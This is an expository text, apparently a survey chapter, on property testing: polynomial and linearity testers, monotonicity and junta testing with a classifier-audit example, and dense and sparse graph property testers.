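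Over the field with two elements, the line test fails even for d = 1, because a line contains only the points x and x + h. The tester can use derivatives instead. The derivative of f in direction h is f(x + h) + f(x), and its degree is at least one lower than that of f. For example, the product x₁x₂ has the derivative h₂x₁ + h₁x₂ + h₁h₂, which has degree 1 in x. Taking d + 1 derivatives therefore reduces a polynomial of degree d to 0. The test picks a random x and d + 1 random directions, queries f at x plus the sum of each subset of those directions, and rejects unless the values add up to 0. For d = 1, it queries the four points x, x + h, x + k and x + h + k, and accepts all affine functions, meaning linear functions with or without an added constant 1.

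Each round takes 2^(d+1) queries. Noga Alon and colleagues proved in 2005 that a round rejects functions at a constant distance from the polynomials of degree d with probability at least of order 1/(d · 2^d). Arnab Bhattacharyya and colleagues raised this bound in 2010 to a constant that depends on neither d nor n, so the number of rounds no longer grows with the degree. When d is below n, a one-sided tester needs at least 2^(d+1) queries, because a polynomial of degree d over bits can fit any values at fewer inputs than that. For degree 10, a round takes 2,048 queries over bits and 12 over a large prime field.

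### When a function barely passes

A function with random values passes about half the rounds of the three-query linearity test. A pass rate slightly above one half is still informative, because the Fourier bound holds at every distance. If f passes 55% of rounds, it agrees with some linear function on at least 55% of inputs. Khot and Mittal call the case of pass rates slightly above one half the "1% regime", as opposed to the "99% regime" of functions that nearly always pass.

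Agreement on 55% of inputs is much less useful than agreement on 90%. A self-correcting vote could be wrong up to 90% of the time. Several linear functions may also agree on 55% of inputs, but there are at most 100, because each has a coefficient of at least 0.1 and the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Measuring the pass rate also takes many queries. By Hoeffding's inequality, 2,397 rounds, or about 7,200 queries, are enough to tell a pass rate of 55% from one of 50% with a 5% chance of error either way.

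The same pass rate is stronger evidence that f is close to an affine function when each round uses more queries. A four-query test checks whether f(x) + f(y) + f(z) = f(x + y + z), and its acceptance probability depends on the fourth powers of the coefficients. If f passes 55% of these rounds, some coefficient has size at least √0.1 ≈ 0.32, so f agrees with an affine function on at least about 66% of inputs. But weak agreement is harder to detect with four queries, because a coefficient of 0.1 adds only 0.0001 to the sum of fourth powers, compared with 0.001 to the sum of cubes in the three-query test.

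### Biased and restricted inputs

All of these results assume that every input is equally likely. Suppose each input bit is 1 with probability p = 0.1, and the distance weights each input by its probability. Each bit of x + y is then 1 with probability 0.18. With 1,000 bits, x and y have about 100 ones each but x + y has about 180, so the third query is an input that would almost never be drawn. A function that is linear on all typical inputs can therefore fail the test because of values that barely affect the distance. Khot and Mittal point out this weakness in an earlier three-query test by Halevy and Kushilevitz, which can reject functions very close to linear.

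To avoid this, a tester can draw k inputs together so that they sum to zero and each one, taken alone, has the right bias. It then checks that the k values of f also sum to 0. Four queries are enough in the 99% regime for any p. In the 1% regime, Khot and Mittal prove that when p is at most 1/2, tests of this kind need at least 1 + 1/p queries, and that this number, rounded up, is enough. With fewer, some functions pass noticeably more than half the time, though their agreement with every linear function tends to one half as n grows.

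The threshold follows from Khot and Mittal's proof that the test works in the 1% regime only if one of the k inputs is independent of each of the others taken singly. Suppose this input has a 1 in some bit position. The k bits in that position add up to zero, so at least one of the other k − 1 inputs must also have a 1 there. By independence, each of them still has a 1 there with probability p, so (k − 1)p must be at least 1. The minimum is three queries for unbiased bits, as in the original test, 11 for p = 0.1, and 101 for p = 0.01.

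The inputs can also be restricted to a set such as the half-slice, which contains only the n-bit strings with exactly n/2 ones. A test on the half-slice must choose x and y so that x + y also has n/2 ones, which requires n to be a multiple of 4. The test can draw x at random, then place half of y's ones where x has a 1 and half where x has a 0.

The Fourier proof doesn't carry over directly, because the squared coefficients now add up to a total that grows like √n. *Low Soundness Linearity Testing on the Half-Slice* (Larsen, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) solves this by replacing f with a function on all n-bit strings that has almost the same coefficients but a bounded sum of squares. The paper shows that if f passes a share s of three-query rounds, it agrees with some linear function on at least a share s of the half-slice, minus a term that vanishes as n grows. In 2024, Kalai, Lifshitz and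 colleagues had proved a similar result for four queries, but with a much smaller constant, so a 99% pass rate guaranteed agreement on only 50.2% of inputs. The new result almost matches the one for unrestricted inputs, but only for very long strings, because one lemma in the proof assumes n is at least 10^8.

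## Checking that a function is monotone or depends on few variables

Suppose a lender's classifier takes n yes-or-no facts about an applicant, each coded so that 1 counts in the applicant's favour, and outputs 1 for approval or 0 for refusal. An auditor may want to know whether the classifier is monotone, meaning that changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never turns an approval into a refusal. The auditor may also want to know whether the classifier depends on only a few of the n facts. A test for dependence on few facts can use the same number of queries for every n, as the linearity test does, but the number needed to test monotonicity grows with n.

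### Comparing inputs that differ in one bit

Monotonicity extends sortedness from lists to functions on bit strings. For two strings x and y of the same length, x ≤ y means that y has a 1 wherever x has one. A function f is monotone if f(x) ≤ f(y) whenever x ≤ y, and a pair of inputs that breaks this rule is a violation. Many pairs, such as 01 and 10, are not comparable, so the rule doesn't apply to them.

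The edge test, which Goldreich and colleagues introduced in 1998, picks a random input, flips a randomly chosen bit, and rejects if the two inputs form a violation. The name comes from picturing the 2^n inputs as the corners of a cube, whose edges join inputs that differ in one bit. A monotone function passes every round.

A round rejects an ε-far function with probability at least ε/n. Swapping the two output values on every violated edge at position 1 removes all violations at that position, and a check of the possible values on four neighbouring inputs shows that it never increases the number of violated edges at another position. Repeating this for positions 2 to n makes the function monotone. In total, the swaps change at most twice as many values as there were violated edges at the start, so an ε-far function has at least ε · 2^n/2 violated edges out of n · 2^n/2.

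By the repetition rule, 2n/ε rounds are enough, so the tester makes O(n/ε) queries. With 50 features and ε = 5%, each round rejects with probability at least 0.1%, so 2,996 rounds, or about 6,000 queries, give at least a 95% chance of rejection.

The edge test can't do much better than this, as shown by the function f(x) = 1 − x₁, which approves exactly the applicants who lack the first point in their favour. Every edge at position 1 is a violation. These 2^n/2 edges have no inputs in common, and each needs at least one of its two values changed, so the function is at distance 1/2 from monotone. No function is further away, because the constants 0 and 1 are both monotone and every function agrees with one of them on at least half of the inputs. Yet a round rejects f only if it picks position 1, which has probability 1/n. For n = 10,000, a 95% chance of rejection takes about 30,000 rounds.

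### Taking longer steps

A better test draws x at random and changes s of its zeros, chosen at random, to ones. Every position is equally likely to be among those s, so each round detects that 1 − x₁ is not monotone with probability s/n. With s = √n, this is 1/√n. For n = 10,000, changing 100 bits at a time reduces the number of rounds from 30,000 to 299. Comparing two independent random inputs doesn't help, because they are almost never comparable. For n = 100, the probability that they are is less than one in a trillion.

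Even longer steps would work better on this function, but they fail on a slight variation of it. About 95% of random inputs have between n/2 − √n and n/2 + √n ones. These inputs form the middle layers. Let f be 1 − x₁ in the middle layers, 0 on inputs with fewer ones and 1 on inputs with more. For n = 10,000, its distance from monotone is still above 0.47. But two comparable inputs that differ in more than 2√n bits cannot both lie in the middle layers, so they never violate monotonicity.

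It is also a mistake for the test to change the same number of bits every time. The parity of all n bits is at distance at least 1/4 from monotone, and the edge test rejects it in half of the rounds. But changing exactly 100 zeros to ones doesn't change the parity, so a test that always does this never rejects. As with sorted lists, the test has to compare inputs at several distances, from one bit up to about √n bits.

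Deeparnab Chakrabarty and C. Seshadhri used longer steps in 2013 to bring the number of queries below n for the first time, to about n^(7/8). Chen, Servedio and Tan (2014), in *New algorithms and lower bounds for monotonicity testing*, reduced it to about n^(5/6) by favouring pairs that are closer together. Subhash Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra then proved an upper bound of Õ(√n/ε²), which is still the best known.

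Their proof depends on how violated edges can be spread over the inputs. The swapping argument shows that the average input touches at least ε violated edges. For the function 1 − x₁, every input touches exactly one violated edge. For odd n, the function that refuses exactly those people with more than half of the points in their favour is also at distance 1/2 from monotone. Its violated edges touch only inputs with about n/2 ones, which are roughly a 1/√n share of all inputs, but each of these inputs touches about n/2 violated edges. The edge test therefore rejects this function with probability about 0.8/√n.

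A function is hard to test if few inputs touch violated edges and each of those inputs touches only a few. Khot, Minzer and Safra ruled this out by proving that the average square root of the number of violated edges at an input is at least of order ε, up to logarithmic factors. If a fraction μ of inputs each touch d violated edges, then μ√d is at least about ε. A random step that changes √(n/d) bits crosses one of those edges with probability about μ√d/√n. For constant ε, this is at least of order 1/√n for any d, up to logarithmic factors. The rest of the proof shows that the other bits changed in the step usually do not hide the violation.

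The square-root inequality is a one-directional version of a theorem by Michel Talagrand about the boundary of a set of bit strings. It replaces the variance of f with the distance from monotone, a substitution that *Directed Hypercube Routing, a Generalized Lehman-Ron Theorem, and Monotonicity Testing* (2024) calls a "big mystery".

Even ignoring its hidden constant and logarithms, the newer bound of √n/ε² is smaller than the edge test's n/ε only if ε is larger than 1/√n. With 50 features, ε would have to be above 14%, so the edge test is the natural choice for the 5% audit above.

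### Why the cost must grow with n

Eldar Fischer and colleagues proved in 2002 that a non-adaptive tester with one-sided error needs at least about √n queries. The variation on 1 − x₁ has n versions, one for each position that could take the place of the first. The tester can reject a version only if two of its queries are comparable, lie in the middle layers and differ at that version's position. Suppose we link every two queries that are comparable and lie in the middle layers. Linked queries differ at no more than 2√n positions. If there are q queries, q − 1 or fewer of these links are enough to leave a path between every two queries that were linked. If those two queries differ at a position, so do two neighbouring queries on the path, so the remaining links cover every version the tester can reject. The tester can therefore reject at most 2√n(q − 1) of the n versions. To reject two thirds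 of them on average, q must be greater than √n/3.

*Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) non-adaptive queries* (Chen, De and colleagues, 2015) proves nearly the same bound for non-adaptive testers with two-sided error. The hard-to-test functions in the proof are weighted votes, which output 1 if the weighted sum of the inputs passes a threshold. A negative weight makes such a function non-monotone.

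Adaptive queries make weighted votes easy to test for monotonicity. The tester in Belovs and Blais (2015), *A Polynomial Lower Bound for Testing Monotonicity*, starts from two random inputs with different outputs and searches between them. Each query roughly halves the number of differing bits until only one differs, and the tester then checks whether that pair violates monotonicity. For 1 − x₁ with n = 10,000, this takes about 17 queries on average, since the search always ends at position 1. For weighted votes in which no weight dominates, O(log n) queries are enough.

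To show that adaptive testers cannot be this fast on every function, Belovs and Blais used random functions that Talagrand had devised. This simplified version comes from *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The construction starts with 2^√n random lists of √n positions each. An input matches a list if it has a 1 at every position on it. For each list, the inputs that match it and no other list form a region, and the regions together cover a constant share of all inputs. Each region has its own secret position, chosen at random. Within a region, the monotone version of the function outputs the input's bit at the secret position, while the other version outputs the opposite bit, which usually makes the function far from monotone. Inputs that match no list get 0, and those that match several get 1.

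To tell the versions apart, a checker must query two inputs in the same region that differ at that region's secret position. For n = 10,000, each list has 100 positions. If the checker changes 100 of an input's roughly 5,000 ones to zeros, the input still matches its list with a probability of about 13%. If it changes 500, the probability is below 3 in 100,000. Changing zeros to ones never breaks the match, but the input must stay in the middle layers because the function is fixed outside them. The checker can therefore explore only about √n of the n positions with each query.

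A checker can speed this up by first finding positions not on the list, then changing those bits to zero while changing equally many others to one. After q queries it has found roughly q√n unlisted positions, so each further query can explore about that many others. About n^(1/4) queries then cover all n positions. Belovs and Blais proved that every tester needs at least about n^(1/4) queries.

Chen, Waingarten and Xie (2017), in *Beyond Talagrand Functions*, raised the bound to about n^(1/3) by adding a second set of lists inside each region. An input matches one of these lists if it has only zeros at the listed positions. Changing many bits from 0 to 1, or many from 1 to 0, now usually takes the input out of its region. Adding a third level in the same way doesn't help, because a checker can explore different regions in parallel and needs to hit the secret position of only one.

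The November 2025 paper by Chen, Chen and colleagues removes this shortcut by giving all regions the same secret position. In the monotone version, each region now outputs a constant, 0 or 1, chosen at random. In the other version, each region outputs either the secret bit or its opposite, also chosen at random. Exploring the same positions in many regions no longer helps. With 2L levels of lists, the lower bound is about n^(1/2 − 1/(4L + 2)), so the exponent is 1/3 for two levels, 0.4 for four and 0.48 for 24.

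More levels also bring the second version closer to monotone, so a tester with about n^0.49 queries might still have existed for functions at distance 0.001 or more. Minzer (2025) ruled this out a month later in *A Distance Amplification Lemma for Monotonicity*. He applies f to many separate inputs and combines the outputs with a fixed monotone function. The combination is monotone if f is, and at least a constant distance from monotone if f is slightly non-monotone. A fast tester for large distances would therefore also give a fast tester for small ones. This means that even adaptive testers need n^(1/2 − o(1)) queries at some fixed distance, where o(1) tends to zero as n grows, so adaptivity saves very few queries in the worst case.

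### What a monotonicity audit gives

A rejection comes with evidence that anyone can check. In the lending example, the evidence is a pair of applicants where one is at least as good as the other on every listed fact, but only the weaker one was approved. An acceptance limits how far the classifier is from monotone, measured on uniformly random inputs. Real applicants are not uniformly random, and testing monotonicity under an unknown distribution is much harder. The limit is also weak if approvals are rare, since a classifier that approves one input in 1,000 is within 0.001 of the constant function 0, which is monotone.

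Many of the queries are needed because the auditor doesn't know which feature is at fault. To check one particular feature, the auditor can sample 299 random edges at that position. If 1% of the edges there are violations, the sample will include at least one with 95% probability, for any n. Checking ten named features this way takes 2,990 edges, or 5,980 queries. The edge test for all 50 features at ε = 5% takes roughly as many. The targeted audit can find rarer violations in the features it covers, but it will miss any in the others.

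The auditor also has to know in which direction each feature should count. When the directions are unknown, the property to test is unateness, which means that each variable only ever pushes the output one way, up or down. Chen, Waingarten and Xie proved that even adaptive testers need about n^(2/3) queries to test unateness.

### Influence: how much a set of variables matters

A k-junta is a function that depends on at most k of its variables. To test whether a function depends on a set S of variables, a checker can draw a random input, replace the values in S with fresh random ones, and see whether the output changes. The probability that it changes is the influence of S. A set has influence 0 exactly when none of its variables ever affects the output. In the function 1 − x₁, the variable x₁ has influence 1/2, because a fresh random bit differs from the old one half of the time. Adding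 variables to a set never lowers its influence.

If f is ε-far from every k-junta, then for any k variables, the remaining variables together have influence of at least ε. Let g be the function that reads only those k variables and outputs the more common value of f for each combination of their values. For a given combination, let p be the share of inputs with that combination on which f differs from g. Two random inputs with that combination have different outputs under f with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at least p because p is at most 1/2. Averaging over all combinations shows that the influence of the remaining variables is at least the distance between f and g, which is greater than ε because g is a k-junta.

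### Finding k + 1 blocks that matter

The tester in Blais (2009), *Testing Juntas Nearly Optimally*, groups the variables into blocks and looks for more than k blocks that affect the output:

1. Assign each variable at random to one of a fixed number of blocks.
2. Draw random inputs x and y. Form z by copying x in the blocks already found to matter and y in all the others.
3. If f(x) and f(z) differ, find a block responsible by binary search. Change half of the differing blocks in x to their values in z, query the result, and continue in the half where the output changes, until only one block is left. Mark it as found.
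4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 12(k + 1)/ε rounds. Reject as soon as k + 1 blocks have turned up, and otherwise accept.

A k-junta always passes, because its relevant variables occupy at most k blocks. If f is ε-far from every k-junta, the tester may wrongly accept it if many relevant variables fall into the same few blocks. Blais proved that with enough blocks, the variables outside any k blocks still have influence of at least ε/2, except with probability 1/6. Each round then finds a new block with probability at least ε/2, so the expected number of rounds until the tester rejects is at most 2(k + 1)/ε. By Markov's inequality, the tester needs more than 12(k + 1)/ε rounds with probability at most 1/6, so the total error is at most 1/3.

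The rounds take O(k/ε) queries and the k + 1 searches take O(k log(k/ε)), for a total of O(k log k + k/ε). Sağlam proved in *Near log-convexity of measured heat in (discrete) time and consequences* (2018) that recognising parities of exactly k variables takes Ω(k log k) queries. Junta testing has the same lower bound, because a checker can recognise such parities by combining a linearity test with junta tests for k and k − 1. For constant ε, Blais's tester is therefore optimal up to a constant factor. A tester must be adaptive to achieve this. According to *Optimal Non-Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing via Local Estimators* (2024), a non-adaptive algorithm by Blais uses about k^(3/2)/ε queries. Tolerant junta testing needs other methods.

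### A worked example with k = 3

A lender claims that its classifier uses only three of 10,000 facts about an applicant (income, savings and employment) and that it approves anyone for whom at least two of the three are favourable. But applicants with certain postcodes are approved only if all three are favourable. Suppose each of these four facts is a random bit. Exactly two of the first three are favourable in three of their eight combinations, and in those cases a function that ignores the postcode must be wrong half the time. The classifier is therefore at distance at least 3/16 from every function of income, savings and employment. The same bound holds for functions that ignore one of those three facts instead of the postcode.

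The auditor uses 128 blocks. The first round has about a 43% chance of finding a block. The chance falls to 36% after one block is found, 28% after two and 19% after three, so finding all four takes 14 rounds on average, or 28 queries. Each binary search takes at most seven more queries, so the average total is at most 56. There is about a 5% chance that two of the four facts share a block, in which case the tester finds at most three blocks and wrongly accepts.

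Searching among single variables removes this risk and increases the number of queries per search only from seven to 14. It also shows which facts matter, since each search ends with two applicants who differ in one fact and get different decisions. One of the four pairs will differ only in postcode. Each round finds a new variable with probability at least ε. For ε = 10%, 76 rounds find four variables with probability at least 95%, so the audit takes at most 208 queries.

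For real classifiers, single variables are usually a better choice than blocks. Blais's original proof uses 10^20 · k^9/ε^5 blocks, or about 2 × 10^29 here, which is far more than the number of variables. *Partially Symmetric Functions are Efficiently Isomorphism-Testable* (2011) reduced the number of blocks to order k².

If no one has claimed a value of k, an auditor can run the tester for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until it accepts. Blais recommends this in *Testing Juntas* as a first step in feature selection. With suitably small error in each run, f is ε-close to a k-junta for the final k and depends on at least k/2 variables. The tester also works if features take more than two values or some values are more common than others, as long as the features are drawn independently. Features in real data are rarely independent, so fresh random values may produce a retired applicant aged 19, and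 the classifier's answer to such an input may not matter in practice.

### Why n drops out for juntas but not for monotonicity

A junta test can change thousands of variables at once, because any difference in output shows that at least one of them matters. Binary search then finds a variable that matters, or a block of variables containing one. Searching for a single variable takes log₂ n queries. Searching for a block takes a number of queries that depends only on the number of blocks, which doesn't depend on n.

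A monotonicity test cannot use most of these differences, because a change in output violates monotonicity only if the inputs are comparable and the larger input has the smaller output. This makes the Talagrand functions hard to test, since long steps leave the region and short steps rarely touch the secret position. The table gives the number of queries that guarantee a 95% chance of rejecting any function at distance more than 0.1.

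| Number of variables | Edge test for monotonicity | Junta test for k = 3, searching single variables |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 6,000 | 180 |
| 10,000 | about 600,000 | 208 |
| 1,000,000 | about 60 million | 232 |

### When the auditor has only random samples

An auditor with a log of past decisions cannot choose the inputs, which usually makes testing monotonicity impractical. If a sample contains no violation, some monotone function fits all of it, so a checker that never rejects monotone functions can reject only if the sample contains a violation. With 100 uniformly random bits per input, it takes about 1.8 million samples before we can expect one comparable pair, and that pair may well not be a violation.

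Juntas with small k are much easier to test. The auditor can check whether any function of three variables fits every sampled decision. With 10,000 variables, there are about 4 × 10^13 such functions. If the classifier is at distance more than 0.1 from all of them, each fits all m samples with probability below 0.9^m, so 327 samples leave at most a 5% chance that any of them fits. This is not many more than the 208 queries above, but a direct search must check 167 billion sets of three variables.

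The number of samples again depends on n. With ten samples and 10,000 variables, almost any pattern of ten decisions matches some variable exactly, so a tester can't tell whether the classifier reads one variable or decides at random. The number of possible functions grows so fast with k that for k = 20 the same method needs about 6.9 million samples, while the query tester needs fewer than 900 queries. Blais's *Testing Juntas* lists as an open problem which restricted settings, such as random samples, allow testing for juntas with substantially less data than learning them.

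## Checking large graphs, dense and sparse

A graph is a set of n vertices, such as people or web pages, with edges joining some pairs of them. There are at least two natural ways to write one down, and the choice determines which queries a checker can make and which graphs count as far from a property. For example, testing whether a graph can be coloured with two colours takes a constant number of queries in one form and about √n in the other.

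### Two ways to write down a graph

The dense model stores a table with one entry for every pair of vertices. A query names two vertices and returns whether an edge joins them. A graph is ε-far from a property if giving it the property means adding or removing more than εn² edges. (Some authors use εn²/2, so values of ε from different papers may not match.)

The bounded-degree model allows each vertex at most d edges and stores a list of neighbours for each vertex. A query specifies a vertex and a number i, and returns the vertex's i-th neighbour if it has one. Here a graph is ε-far from a property if more than εdn edges have to change for it to have the property.

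A network of a million users with 100 contacts each has 50 million edges. In the dense model with ε = 1%, a graph of this size is far from a property only if more than 10 billion edges have to change. Deleting every edge of the network takes 50 million changes, so the network is within 0.00005 of the empty graph, which has no triangles. A dense-model tester may therefore accept the network as triangle-free without making any queries. In the bounded-degree model, the threshold is one million edges, or 2% of the network's edges.

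Some other properties are trivial to test in the dense model because every graph is close to having them. Goldreich (2016), in *Lecture Notes on Testing Graph Properties in the Dense Graph Model*, gives connectivity as an example. Adding at most n − 1 edges connects any graph, so every graph is 1/n-close to connected.

A checker who has chosen the dense model by mistake can tell from the sample. In the network above, 1,000 random users form 499,500 pairs, but only about 50 are in contact. If the contacts are random, fewer than 1 in 5,000 such samples contain a cycle of odd length, so a test for two-colourability would almost always accept, even though making the network two-colourable would require removing about 40% of its edges.

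### Two-colourability in dense graphs

A graph is two-colourable, or bipartite, if we can colour its vertices red and blue so that every edge joins a red vertex to a blue one. A graph is two-colourable exactly when it has no cycle of odd length. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron's tester samples some vertices, queries the pairs among them, and accepts if the sampled graph is two-colourable. Its error is one-sided because any part of a two-colourable graph is also two-colourable, so the tester always accepts such a graph.

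To see why a small sample is enough, suppose the graph is ε-far from two-colourable. Then every colouring leaves more than εn² edges with both ends the same colour, because deleting those edges would make the colouring valid. The proof divides the sample into a set U of t vertices and m further pairs of vertices.

1. *U forces most of the other colours.* Fix a colouring of U. Any vertex with a neighbour in U must take the opposite colour to that neighbour. (If it has neighbours of both colours, we may pick either.)
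2. *The unforced vertices touch few edges.* Vertices with fewer than εn/4 neighbours touch at most εn²/4 edges in total. If t = (4/ε) ln(24/ε), then with probability at least 5/6, at most εn/4 of the other vertices have no neighbour in U, and these also touch at most εn²/4 edges.
3. *A random pair exposes the colouring.* More than εn²/2 edges therefore join two vertices that are forced to have the same colour. A random pair of vertices is such an edge with probability greater than ε, so m pairs all miss with probability at most e^(−εm).
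4. *No colouring of U survives.* U has 2^t colourings, so the chance that any of them passes all m pairs is at most 2^t · e^(−εm). This is below 1/6 if m is at least (0.7t + 1.8)/ε.

For ε = 10%, we can take t = 220 and m = 1,558. Checking each of the m pairs, and both vertices of each pair against every vertex in U, takes about 690,000 queries for any n. Ron calls this the "enforce-and-test approach" because U enforces a colouring, which we then test using the remaining vertices.

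Later proofs need a much smaller sample. According to *Polynomial Property Testing* (Gishboliner and Shapira, 2025), Õ(k/ε) vertices are enough to test k-colourability, and every tester needs at least about 1/ε. Querying all pairs among Õ(1/ε) vertices takes Õ(1/ε²) queries. For two colours, Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan proved that non-adaptive testers need at least about 1/ε² queries and adaptive ones at least about 1/ε^(3/2).

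Deciding exactly whether three colours are enough is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time. The tester avoids this problem because it only has to colour the sample, whose size doesn't depend on n. Rubinfeld and Shapira point out in *Sublinear Time Algorithms* that how hard a property is to test is not directly related to how hard it is to decide exactly.

### Triangles and the removal lemma

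A triangle consists of three vertices that are all joined to one another. A graph that is ε-far from triangle-free contains more than εn²/3 triangles with no edges in common. We can find them by picking triangles one after another, without reusing an edge, until no more can be picked. Deleting all the edges of the chosen triangles destroys every triangle in the graph, so there must be more than εn² of those edges.

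This doesn't yet give a useful tester. There are about n³/6 ways to choose three vertices, so if these were the only triangles, three random vertices might form one with probability only about 2ε/n. But by the triangle removal lemma, which Imre Ruzsa and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1978, an ε-far graph has at least δn³ triangles, where δ depends on ε but not on n. Three random vertices then form a triangle with probability at least 6δ, so 1/(2δ) random triples include one with 95% probability.

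The usual proof starts from Szemerédi's regularity lemma, which divides the vertices of any graph into T groups of equal size so that the edges between nearly every pair of groups look random, meaning spread evenly over all large parts of the two groups. The next step is to delete the edges inside groups, between groups that don't look random, and between groups with very few edges. With suitable settings this removes fewer than εn² edges, so at least one triangle survives. Its corners lie in three groups with many random-looking edges between them, and three such groups contain many triangles, about (n/T)³ times a power of ε.

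The proof gives a very large bound on T, a tower of twos (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is polynomial in 1/ε. Timothy Gowers showed that the regularity lemma requires towers of this kind. Jacob Fox proved the removal lemma without the regularity lemma, which reduces the tower's height to order log(1/ε). But a tower of only five twos already has 19,729 digits, so reading the whole graph would be more practical than relying on this guarantee.

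The best known lower bound is far smaller, though it grows faster than any power of 1/ε. It comes from sets of whole numbers in which no three are evenly spaced. One such set, A, contains 1,024 numbers between 1 and 29,525, each of them one more than a sum of different powers of 3. A graph built from A has three sets of vertices, X, Y and Z, numbered from 1 up to 29,525, 59,050 and 88,575 respectively. For every x in X and every a in A, three edges form a triangle between x in X, x + a in Y and x + 2a in Z.

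Any triangle in this graph goes up by some a from X to Y, by some b from Y to Z, and by some 2c from X to Z. So a + b = 2c, which makes a, c and b evenly spaced unless they are all equal. The triangles we drew are therefore the only ones, and no two of them share an edge. To make the graph larger, we can replace each vertex with s copies and each edge with all s² edges between the copies. The graph's distance from triangle-free stays at about 0.001, and three random vertices form a triangle with a probability of 1 in 31 million.

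A checker who draws triples independently needs about 92 million of them to find a triangle in this graph with 95% probability. Checking all the pairs among 820 random vertices takes far fewer queries, about 336,000, and such a sample contains three triangles on average. Felix Behrend's denser sets of numbers give the general lower bound of (1/ε)^Ω(log 1/ε).

Samples of this size are practical, but no one has proved that they are large enough for every graph. If none of 300 random triples forms a triangle, the 3/m rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of all triples do. Only the removal lemma converts that share into a bound on the graph's distance from being triangle-free, and its proven bounds are too weak to be useful at this scale.

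### What a constant number of queries can test in dense graphs

All the dense-model testers above sample vertices and query the pairs among them. Goldreich and Trevisan proved that if some tester for a property makes q queries, then sampling O(q) vertices and querying all pairs among them also works. This method therefore needs at most roughly the square of the smallest possible number of queries.

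Noga Alon and Asaf Shapira showed that this method works with one-sided error for every hereditary property, one that a graph keeps when vertices are removed. Being triangle-free and being k-colourable are both hereditary. The tester accepts if the sampled graph has the property. The sample size is constant for each ε, but Gishboliner and Shapira note that it can grow arbitrarily fast as ε shrinks if the property forbids infinitely many subgraphs.

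Alon and Shapira also proved a converse for testers that simply check whether the sample has the property. Such a tester works only if the property is nearly hereditary, meaning that there is some hereditary property that every graph with the original property has and that no large graph far from the original property has.

A tester with two-sided error can also handle properties such as having a certain share of all possible edges. In 2009, Alon, Fischer, Newman and Shapira characterised the properties that such testers can check with a constant number of queries. Roughly, a property is testable in this way exactly when a summary based on the regularity lemma, listing the share of possible edges present between each pair of vertex groups, is enough to tell whether the graph is close to the property.

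A constant number can still be hopelessly large, so it matters which properties need only polynomially many queries in 1/ε. The survey by Gishboliner and Shapira collects what was known in 2025:

- Partition properties, such as being k-colourable, having a cut with a given number of edges, or having a fully connected group of a given size, need a sample polynomial in k and 1/ε, where k is the number of parts.
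- Having no copy of a fixed graph F needs polynomially many queries exactly when F is two-colourable. The four-cycle is therefore cheap to test for, and the triangle is not. Any graph with εn² edges already contains many copies of a two-colourable F, so a far graph cannot hide them.
- The rules are stricter for induced copies, in which the missing edges must match F as well as the edges. A polynomial number is enough if F is a path with at most four vertices or the complement of one. It is not enough for any other F, except possibly the four-cycle and its complement. For these, the best known bound is exponential in a power of 1/ε.

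Gishboliner and Shapira also give a condition that covers many properties at once. Suppose a property forbids a finite list of induced subgraphs. If the list includes a two-colourable graph, the complement of a two-colourable graph, and a graph whose vertices split into a fully connected set and a set with no internal edges, then polynomially many queries are enough to test the property. Graphs with such a property have a much simpler partition than the regularity lemma provides, with only polynomially many groups. Nearly every pair of groups has either almost all possible edges between them or almost none.

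Sampling also helps protect the privacy of people in a network. *Private Graph Property Testing* (Fichtenberger, Gentle and colleagues, 2026) requires differential privacy, which means that changing one person's edges may change the probability of either verdict only by a small factor. No useful tester with one-sided error can meet this requirement exactly. Such a tester has zero probability of rejecting a graph with the property, so it would also need zero probability of rejecting any graph that differs in one person's edges. Changing one person's edges at a time can turn any graph into any other, so the tester could never reject at all. The paper's private testers therefore sometimes flip their verdict at random. Any one person is rarely in the sample, so the flips can be rare too, and the private version of a tester that makes q queries needs at most 2q² queries.

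### Connectivity in sparse graphs

In the bounded-degree model, connectivity is no longer trivial, but a few short searches can test it. We can join c components in a chain by adding c − 1 edges. If a component has no room for its new edges under the degree limit d, it must contain a cycle (for d of at least 2), and deleting one edge of that cycle makes room at two vertices without splitting the component. Connecting the graph therefore takes fewer than 2c changes, so a graph that is ε-far from connected must have more than εdn/2 components.

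Most of these components are small. At most εdn/4 of them can have 4/(εd) vertices or more, because together they have only n vertices. More than εdn/4 components are therefore smaller than that, and each contains at least one vertex, so a random vertex lies in a small component with probability greater than εd/4. This gives the following test:

1. Pick a random vertex.
2. Search outwards through its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, until the search has found 4/(εd) vertices or has nowhere left to go.
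3. Reject if the search ran out before finding the whole graph.

Each search takes at most 4/ε queries, and O(1/(εd)) starting points are enough. The total is O(1/(ε²d)), the bound Raskhodnikova gives in *Sublinear Algorithms*. For d = 10 and ε = 1%, a small component has fewer than 40 vertices, and a random vertex lies in one with probability greater than 2.5%. The tester therefore needs 119 searches of at most 400 queries each, or at most 47,600 queries in total, to reject any far graph with 95% probability, however many vertices the graph has.

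Searching equally far from every starting point uses more queries than necessary. A component with 30 vertices takes longer to search than an isolated vertex, but a random starting point is 30 times as likely to land in it. The tester can therefore run many short searches and only a few long ones, using Õ(1/ε) queries in total.

### Two-colourability in sparse graphs

In a sparse graph, an odd cycle still proves that the graph isn't two-colourable, but every odd cycle may be long. In a random graph with n vertices and three edges at each vertex, the surroundings of most vertices look like a tree up to a distance of order log n. A tree is always two-colourable, so a short search from one of these vertices finds no odd cycle.

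*Near-optimal quantum query lower bounds on bipartiteness and expansion testing* (Kayal, Sen and Szabó, 2026) shows the difficulty using a sparse random graph in which each edge is labelled 0 for "same colour" or 1 for "different colours". In one version, every vertex has a secret random colour and the labels match these colours. In the other, the labels are coin flips, and with high probability no colouring comes close to satisfying them all. As long as the edges a checker has found contain no cycle, their labels look like independent coin flips in both versions.

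Replacing each edge labelled 0 with a path of two edges, and each edge labelled 1 with a path of three, turns this into an ordinary two-colouring problem. The ends of a two-edge path must have the same colour, and those of a three-edge path must have different colours. A tester can tell the versions apart only by finding a cycle. After q queries, the chance that the next edge leads back to a vertex already found is of order q/n, so the chance of having found a cycle is of order q²/n. A tester therefore needs at least about √n queries. In a graph with a trillion vertices, 10,000 queries have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a cycle.

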